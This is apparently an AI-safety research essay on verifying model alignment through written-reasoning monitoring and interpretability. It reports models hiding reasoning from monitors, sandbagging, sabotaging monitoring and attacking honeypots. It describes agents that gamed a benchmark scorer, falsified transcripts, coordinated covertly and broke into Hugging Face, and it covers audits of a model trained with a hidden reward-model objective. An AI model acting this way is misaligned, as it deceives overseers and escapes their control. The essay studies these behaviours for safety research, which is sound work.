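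The evidence from 2025 was fairly encouraging. According to summaries on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use paraphrased versions of its reasoning didn't worsen its performance, which is some evidence that the exact wording didn't contain a hidden code. Later that year, Anthropic's researchers found that monitoring both reasoning and outputs stopped the models of the time from reasoning about malicious tasks undetected. They had also found that models don't always state their real reasons, and doubted that reading the reasoning would be enough. So there was a reasonable case for relying on written reasoning when a task was hard enough to require it, but that case depended on how much a model could do without writing its reasoning down.

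### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how far an observer can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its outputs and written reasoning.

To measure this, OpenAI gives a model a task and asks a monitor what the model did, for instance whether it cheated. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or all of these. Its score combines the share of real cases it catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. If we multiply the two shares, a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero.

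Monitors that saw only the reasoning and monitors that saw everything generally scored lower on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the drop for reasoning-only monitors to Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. When the two models wrote equally long reasoning, the gap mostly closed, except in the health test. Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra, but that offers limited reassurance. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them more clumsily.

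OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also measured abilities that would help a model evade a monitor.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such an instruction (AISI's own test) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of competition maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
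| Deliberately wrong answers that a monitor of the reasoning catches, when the model has orders to evade it (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The instructions in the top two rows are harmless, such as alternating capital and small letters. They matter because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time in OpenAI's test. The maths figure is the most directly relevant to the argument for trusting written reasoning, because it measures how much a model can do without writing any. AISI warns that the figure may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training.

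The last row concerns sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. When told to sandbag, both models lowered their accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9%. If a model sandbags on 20 questions and the monitor has an independent 11% chance of catching each one, it catches at least one about 90% of the time. But this is only useful if the monitor rarely mistakes an honest error for a deliberate one. Checking more questions doesn't help when the catch rate is zero, as it was for Astra on a software-engineering benchmark. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

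Most of these results show what Astra can do when told to, not what it tends to do. One experiment comes closer to showing its tendencies. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a honeypot, a decoy server planted for the test, and a monitor reading only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, even though nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Some successful attacks came with no written reasoning at all.

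OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has so much more control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning during training, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture didn't cause the increase. Astra's control grew during training, along with what it could do without writing anything down. If both come from greater capability, written reasoning will become worse evidence as models improve, even if developers avoid training on it.

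### What still has to appear on the page

The original argument still holds for problems that are hard enough. OpenAI gave Astra software tasks and a secret maths problem, and told it to hide the numerical answer in its code without being caught. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor with access to everything detected the extra work every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't conceal long reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

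A model's actions also provide much evidence of misbehaviour. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught every successful attack on the honeypot, including those where Astra had information about a monitor. In another evaluation, OpenAI asked Astra to sabotage a copy of its own systems, for example by disabling monitoring, while doing a genuine coding task. A specialised monitor with the full record caught almost all of the successful sabotage. In one case it missed, Astra had presented the change as a narrow, permitted test. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well, and sometimes did not give the sabotage a high enough priority to alert the security team.

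Monitors are much better at catching sabotage than sandbagging. An observer can see that a model has switched off a monitor, but a wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't find the right one or deliberately withheld it.

### Asking the model in other ways

Testers who don't trust a model's account of itself can ask several copies the same question separately and compare the answers. If a cover story requires one invented detail, with ten equally likely choices, three copies that can't communicate will all agree by luck only one time in a hundred. But copies of a model have the same weights, so they may tend to produce the same lie without communicating. Simple denials are also easy to keep consistent, so the method works best on elaborate lies.

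Another approach is to train the model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. Anthropic introduced a technique for this, called "introspection adapters", in April 2026 and found that it also worked on models whose fine-tuning had been very different. The technique requires access to the weights, but the evidence it produces is still text. An admission is valuable if investigators can check it, but a denial is weaker evidence because the training might not have worked for the behaviour in question.

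Testers can also edit a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that it isn't being tested, and see what it does next. This depends on the model using its written reasoning. The edit may have less effect on a model like Astra, which can often reach an answer without written reasoning.

### More realistic scenarios

OpenAI's most realistic test of Astra used 54,218 past tasks on which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra and Sol each continued the tasks from the same point, while another model simulated the tools' responses. When a judge model compared Astra's continuation with the original record, it picked Astra's as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

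A monitor flagged Astra for severe misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. OpenAI counts as severe anything a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. However, the monitor judged the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating statements. This could explain the whole difference only if the monitor missed more than half of the cases in Astra that it would have caught in Sol. That seems unlikely for the severe cases OpenAI describes, which involve visible actions such as using a service's credentials without permission, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

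Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags when runs where either model voiced suspicion were excluded. This excludes only the runs where a model wrote down its suspicion, so it is a weaker check on a model that writes down less.

A model that suspects it is being tested can look better or worse than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises and found that it attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI couldn't tell how much of this behaviour occurred because Astra had guessed that the targets were fake. If that was the reason, the test makes the model look worse than it is. Apollo Research, which tests models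 for deception, found stated suspicion of being tested in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence for or against alignment.

Anthropic has the same difficulty with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the model scored high on evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A high score means that internal readings connect the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct for it. The score also counts against doing without white-box evidence, because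 Anthropic used such evidence to judge how far it could trust its behavioural tests.

### Catching an overt saboteur

In January 2026 Anthropic tested its pre-deployment audit on model organisms it had trained to sabotage the company overtly, and reported that the audit can catch such a model. This matters because an audit that missed an overt saboteur would be of little use. The result counts against premise 2 only to the extent that the audit relied on outside methods rather than internal ones to catch the model.

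Passing an audit is much weaker evidence against sabotage that is rare or looks like a mistake than against overt sabotage. Suppose one model in ten is misaligned, and half of the misaligned models sabotage overtly and half subtly. If an audit catches every overt saboteur, one subtle saboteur in five and no aligned models, a model that passes still has about a 4% chance of being misaligned. All of the remaining risk comes from subtle saboteurs, so better tests for overt sabotage can't reduce it.

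There is reason to think the catch rate for subtle sabotage is lower. Anthropic found in 2025 that models could quietly underperform on machine-learning experiments and research decisions without simple monitors detecting it. In May 2026 the company released SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts that exploit blind spots in the best monitoring systems.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research group Redwood Research. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

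Investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents did from transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. About 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their use of the board also shows that reports from separate copies of a model can't always be treated as independent evidence.

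*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the board's messages. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out having missed better attempts. The agents believed that a scorer would read these records. Investigators can use other logs to check a claim about which server an agent contacted, but they have no such independent record of why the agent contacted it.

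METR also couldn't query the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. Investigators therefore couldn't put the model back in a similar situation, change one detail and see whether it behaved differently. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

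Henry found that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's own contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". As far as the reports indicate, nobody examined the model's internals, so the incident can't show whether internal evidence would have explained more. It does show that transcripts can establish much about what agents did but little about why they did it.

The incident also supports monitoring written reasoning. According to OpenAI's report, which Henry quotes, the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running at the time. OpenAI later built the honeypot test to see whether its models would attack systems outside their assigned task. Without OpenAI's usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra mounted none. OpenAI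 cautions that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary in real use. The problem isn't confined to OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI test.

### How much of premise 2 survives

If verification means proof, premise 2 still holds. Written reasoning is part of a model's output, so reading it gives the tester in Santos-Grueiro's theorem more evidence of the same kind. The tester can then rule out some misaligned policies, but not one whose reasoning also looks innocent in every test.

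How well outside evidence can bound the probability of a flaw depends on the flaw. It works well against misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or leaves obvious traces, such as the Hugging Face attack, which did both. It works badly against misbehaviour that a model can carry out in a few unwritten steps and that looks like an honest mistake, such as sandbagging on a test of dangerous abilities or half-hearted work on safety research. Astra's results suggest that this second group is growing, because plans that an earlier model would have had to write down may now fit into a single pass.

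Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for Astra than it was for the models of 2025, but it is still stronger than the evidence supports. The failure of present methods doesn't show that all outside methods must fail, and OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the loss in future models. OpenAI also says it won't accept further loss beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. One alternative it is considering is monitoring activations, which would provide white-box evidence, but a probe could do this without a list of labelled features.

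## Whether features are real parts of the model

Premise 3 depends on a list of features revealing aims that nobody thought to probe for. But a sparse autoencoder returns a list of directions whatever activations researchers feed it, and the list depends partly on the autoencoder's random starting point, size and sparsity penalty. To draw conclusions about a model from such a list, researchers need some reason to think that its entries come from the model and not from the autoencoder.

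Researchers have examined whether features are real parts of the model by testing the methods used to find them. Two runs of a method on the same model should agree on its features. A run on an untrained model with random weights should find no features, and a run on a model whose features are already known should find those features. The label given to each feature should also be accurate.

### Retraining the autoencoder

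In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 entries and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random numbers that set their initial weights.

The entries come out in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired them up. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Each entry has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. They counted an entry as shared if both directions gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly lenient, since it lets two directions differ by up to about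 45 degrees.

The two lists shared 42% of their entries. Lists of 131,000 entries for a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared 30%. Some of the unmatched entries looked meaningful. One list had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The entry paired with it in the other list responded to characters embedded in longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder could not have known that the Supreme Court entry was missing.

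Training more autoencoders and pooling their lists of features only slowly reduces the share of features that appear in just one list. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical list still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero.

How much autoencoders disagree depends on their design. Those that penalize total strength agreed with one another more than those with the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries. Earlier studies of shorter lists for GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. Longer training increased agreement, but longer lists reduced it. This is a problem for anyone who needs a long list to catch an aim that nobody anticipated.

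These percentages may overstate the problem. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in a new training run. The stable features contributed most to rebuilding activations and preserving the model's predictions, while the unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. An experiment with artificial data suggests that autoencoders can agree on a small region of the activation space but divide it into different features. In that case, the region would be a real part of the model even though the particular features used to divide it would not.

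### Splitting and absorption

The length of the list also changes what is on it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any list could be canonical, meaning unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They took autoencoders of eight sizes for GPT-2 Small, from 768 entries to 98,304, and moved entries from larger ones into smaller ones. An entry that improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of activations carried information the autoencoder had lacked, and one that worsened the reconstruction duplicated information it already had.

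The smaller lists were incomplete. Of the 1,536 entries in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the list of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". A longer list fills such gaps, but nothing in the results suggests a length at which no gaps would remain.

Many other entries in the longer lists were finer versions of entries in the shorter ones, a pattern known as feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*. A small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a format that writes computer data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, for the letters, the digits and encoded text. Splitting is harmless if the investigator knows about all the pieces. But if a feature for deceiving the user split into features for flattery, omission and false reports, an investigator who watched only the last would miss the other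 two.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe a case from earlier work in which an autoencoder has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The general feature can fail to activate on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose that "starts with L" and everything else about "lion" are two perpendicular directions of length 1. Rebuilding the activation for "lion" from two separate entries takes a strength of 1 for each, or 2 in total. A single entry that points diagonally between them can rebuild it with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the single entry, as it favoured the law arrow in the toy case. The general "starts with L" feature then doesn't activate on "lion", even though its label implies that it should.

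Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own autoencoders, though the available measure was designed for a different part of the network. If absorption did affect a general feature for deception, an investigator relying on that feature would have trouble finding the exceptions, because the feature would not activate in them.

### Several lists can fit the same activations

Leask and colleagues use a toy example to show how two lists can both be correct. A network represents three colours and three shapes. One autoencoder has six entries, one for each colour and each shape, and uses two of them to describe a blue square. Another has nine entries, one for each combination, and describes the blue square with a single entry. Both rebuild every activation without error. By the same arithmetic as for "lion", the penalty is lower for the list of nine, even if the network itself handles colour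 and shape separately.

Something similar seems to happen in real models. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a large autoencoder from a few simpler parts. It rebuilt a direction for Albert Einstein from parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

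This shows that the entries can be divided, but it's less clear that the parts are more basic. The entry for rugby split into sports, sports leagues, references to Ireland and words starting with R, which seem more like associations with rugby than components of the concept. The parts also accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

Every candidate list of features reconstructs the activations, so the activations alone can't show which list is the model's own, but the rest of the network might. If later layers respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, then colour is a separate feature for that network. Researchers can look for this by changing a feature and seeing what else changes. But one layer might use colour separately while another uses colour and shape combined, in which case no single list would be right.

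The choice of feature list could affect what looks suspicious to an auditor. One autoencoder might represent an activation as "the user is mistaken" plus "leave it uncorrected", while another represents the same activation as "politeness to customers". Both could be equally accurate by the measure used to train them, but only the first would lead an auditor to investigate further.

### Features in a model that has learned nothing

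A model with random weights has no aims and outputs gibberish. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such models as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They then trained autoencoders on the original and randomised models, had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and tested how well the labels predicted which words activated each feature.

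In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, but in the smallest, the randomised versions scored noticeably worse. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so two occurrences of "lion" had different vectors. Scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests an explanation. In a randomised network, "lion" still enters as the same numbers every time, and the network's arithmetic is random but fixed, so it preserves much of that regularity. An autoencoder can then find a direction for "lion", and a language model can label it correctly, even though the label describes a pattern in the text that the network did not learn.

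Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while features in the randomised models mostly stuck to one token or a few. Features in trained models may therefore still be real, but the experiment shows that a high label score is weak evidence that training produced them. This matters for verifying alignment because a model gets its aims, intended or not, from training.

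### Data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, although nobody would know either number for a real model.

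When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly strong reconstruction. Yet one of those designs found only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them, so it was possible to find them.

Korznikov and colleagues then made the data more realistic by letting some features occur in about one activation in 16 and others in as few as one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Missing a feature that is active once in 100,000 activations adds almost nothing to the average error, so training does little to make an autoencoder learn it. An aim that affects a model only in unusual situations might well be represented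 by such a rare feature.

The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, and Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to make the task harder. The results also show that a more accurate design can be less consistent between runs. TopK did best here, but it was less consistent across seeds than the older designs in Paulo and Belrose's study. Two runs may agree because both have found the right features, or because the penalty pushes both towards the same mistake.

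For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built autoencoders that were deliberately limited in what they could learn. One kind kept every decoder direction fixed at its random starting point. Another let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from where it began. They trained both kinds, with 73,728 entries each, on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with ordinary autoencoders.

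The softer version's labels scored almost as well as the ordinary one's, 0.88 against 0.90. It did equally well on a test of editing facts, in which researchers swap features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

But the softer version still leaves plenty of room for learning, because a direction that can turn by 37 degrees can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point. The fully fixed version is a cleaner comparison, and it did clearly worse than the ordinary autoencoder on some tests. In one design it explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85%, and in another it scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. But on detecting a concept such as sentiment from the single best entry,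 both scored 0.70 at one setting. Some of the 73,728 directions will track sentiment by chance, and the test picks the one that does it best. This result is the most damaging for feature-level reading, because an investigator who searches a long list for a "deception" feature is also picking the best match from many thousands of candidates.

### Representing deception and deceiving

Feature labels are often only roughly right. Paulo and Belrose scored the labels for lists of 32,768 features on a test where guessing would give 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

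A label can score well and still be far too broad, because the tests use equal numbers of excerpts that do and don't activate the feature. Suppose a label gives the right answer for 90% of both kinds, and the feature is active in one text out of a thousand. The label then fits about 10% of all texts, a hundred times as many as activate the feature. An investigator who sees the feature active can be fairly confident that the label applies, but the labelled concept may still be present when the feature is inactive.

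Even a perfect label wouldn't show whether a model is deceiving someone or only representing deception. A feature that responds to every text about deception, and to nothing else, would be active while a model summarises a spy novel, drafts a fraud policy, assesses whether the user is lying or explains why it won't help someone cheat. It could even be active while the model checks its own report for misleading claims, the opposite of what the label suggests. A feature labelled "deception" supplies at most the content of a thought, which philosophers distinguish from the attitude a person takes towards that content. Someone can believe, fear, intend or merely imagine that a colleague will be deceived.

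The usual labelling method makes this gap easy to overlook. The excerpts used to label the feature come from large collections of text, so they mostly describe deception by fictional characters, fraudsters and politicians. They show that the feature responds to deception as a topic, but they give little or no information about what happens inside this model when it misleads its own user.

The inference can also fail in the other direction. A model may have learned that reassuring reports earn higher rewards, and produce them without representing them as deceptive. Whether that counts as deception depends on the definition, but the user ends up with the same false belief, and a search for a deception feature would find nothing.

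To link a feature to deception, researchers have to record its activity in runs where other evidence shows whether the model deceived anyone. Suppose they find it active in 90% of deceptive runs and in 5% of honest ones, because honest work sometimes involves the topic of deception. If one run in a hundred is deceptive, an active feature raises the probability of deception from 1% to about 15%. That would be an excellent reason to read the transcript, but too little evidence to conclude that the model deceived anyone.

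### Useful without being unique

Many of the researchers behind these results still think autoencoders are worth using. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the length of the list to suit the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard a list of features as one useful way to divide up the activations, without claiming that it is exhaustive. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests, and say that clearly beating their handicapped versions would be stronger evidence that a design had learned real features.

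The defence is fairly persuasive. Postal districts and constituencies divide the same country differently, and both can predict how a street will vote. If a feature reliably predicts that a model is about to delete a file, or if amplifying it reliably makes the model talk about a bridge, then it has some real connection to what the model computes, even if another autoencoder would have produced different features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) takes a similar direction, describing how Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up the ambition of fully reverse-engineering models in favour of working directly on safety problems. How well autoencoders do on practical tasks is a separate, empirical question.

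However, usefulness is a much better basis for finding flaws than for ruling them out. A feature can expose a flaw even if another autoencoder lacks that feature. But the absence of an active feature for a flaw is evidence against the flaw only if investigators know how often the list would include such a feature and how often that feature would be active if the model had the flaw. The experiments on seeds, list length and artificial data all suggest that a single list could easily omit the feature. The list also doesn't cover the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which was 15% of the variance even in the better of Korznikov and colleagues' examples.

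### Reading the neurons directly

All of these problems arise because researchers read the model through a second network. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly don't need one. His working hypothesis is that the interpretable parts of a network are its own neurons, and that the field misread the evidence for superposition. If he is right, it no longer matters whether an autoencoder retrained with another seed finds different features, because a trained model's neurons are fixed.

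Cammarata begins with InceptionV1, the image-recognition model that supplied the best-known evidence. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview with him, he now thinks it responded to a V shape that both share. In another famous case, the model seemed to store information about cars in a combination of neurons for dogs, which later neurons could read. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit in 2019, now reports that no later neuron reads the combination.

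He also retrained the model with standard improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that made sense rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He then varied the size over a 300-fold range and found that the neurons of smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that a network with too little room will pack unrelated concepts together.

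For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately. About 90% of these sides have one main job, roughly 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He argues that many neurons appear to mix several jobs because their original job expanded during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak activity gets.

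That dependence matters because an explanation found afterwards can make almost any mixture look like one job. Prediction is a stricter test. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a disabled neuron's activity with activity simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage. Agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

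Passing these tests is much harder than producing a plausible label, though accuracy against random text has the base-rate weakness described above. The descriptions also work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these are the ones that matter, since removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

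The same news summary reports that Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, because someone can know what most of the parts respond to without knowing what they do together.

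inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, puts numbers on that difficulty. The post measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. If 3% of those 286,000 were unexplained, that would leave some 8,600 unexplained neurons at work on every token. The post also found that Tigges and colleagues' figure leaves out a sub-network that is always switched on. With it included, their method keeps about 18% of active neurons instead of 7.8%. None of this tests the claim that 90% have one main job, which the post leaves to a later study.

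Even if neurons are legible, the rest of the network might not be. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about the neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total of activations through which layers pass information to one another. The stream has far fewer entries than there are neurons writing to it, so it has more need for compression. An investigator could then understand what each neuron responds to and still need something like an autoencoder to read the information passed between them. And a neuron for deception would not distinguish a model that is deceiving someone from one that is reading about deception any better than a feature for deception would.

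## Whether reading features uncovers hidden objectives

Researchers test whether reading features exposes flaws in practice by using model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted flaw. They keep the flaw secret from a group of investigators and see who finds it and how. It matters how feature reading compares with simpler methods, because it adds little if a few well-chosen questions would have revealed the same flaw.

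### A model trained to please its grader

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which Amodei described in his essay. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an objective that exploits a standard stage of training. In that stage, a second network, the reward model, imitates human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot could use information about those mistakes to earn high scores for bad answers.

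The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained Haiku on synthetic blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that described the biases as established facts. This taught the model about the biases but didn't make it exploit them, so a second round of training reinforced it for exploiting 47 of the 52.

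The model then also exploited the other five, and new biases that the researchers introduced during testing. The only thing that connects chocolate in an omelette with the other 51 behaviours is the model's belief that reward models score them all highly. This generalisation is good evidence that the model had acquired an objective, scoring well with reward models, and not just 47 separate habits. At first the model readily admitted this, but the researchers then trained it never to reveal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

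Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After exploring the model freely, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams attributed the behaviours to reward-model biases and identified all 52. The fourth team failed, and it was the only one without access to the training data.

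The teams catalogued the model's odd answers and asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening of its answer as a private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued with a reminder to keep quiet about reward models. The breakthrough came when a team found the small part of the training data that described the biases. The team could then read the list of biases there or ask the model about them in detail.

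### How features helped

On the team that did best, one researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find the training documents about reward-model biases in 90 minutes. The team gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One of these features was most active on those documents.

Anthropic later recognised a simpler explanation for this result, which had at first looked like the extraction of information the model contained but would not output. The prompt and the planted documents both discuss unintended behaviour in AI systems, so anyone searching the training data for text like the prompt might find the documents without examining the model. The researchers tried this with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and it worked equally well.

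Features did better in another test. Suppose an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe the model wrote and wants to know why. A semantic search with the recipe as the query returns more recipes. But the features active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model biases as well as those for cooking. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and confirmed that they caused the chocolate. Here a feature points to an explanation that the auditor had no reason to look for, which is what premise 3 requires. However, the researchers studied individual techniques after the game, when they already knew the answer. A blinded auditor would have had to recognise a feature about reward models as the important one on a list mostly about food.

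### The planted documents

These results are harder to interpret because the training data described the model's hidden objective in plain English. Marks writes in a comment on the work that this plausibly helped every technique the auditors used. It may have given the model knowledge of its own motives that it could put into words, even if it did not. When the researchers gave the finished model an empty prompt, 2.4% of its outputs revealed information about the biases. At that rate, an auditor who collected 100 outputs this way would have about a 91% chance of seeing at least one that did. Marks expects the rate would have been close to zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training data.

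A model that learned the same objective only through reward might never have been trained on text describing it. The model could still have a feature connected to the objective, but auditors who looked up the texts that activate that feature would not find any that reveal the objective.

The planted documents can also help by influencing which features the autoencoder learns. Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) instead used an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and read its features. In one run, the features led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for advice about a trip to Switzerland, the model told it to pack bottled water.

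A single agent solved the game only 13% of the time, held back by a tendency to fixate on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and test the agent. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning.

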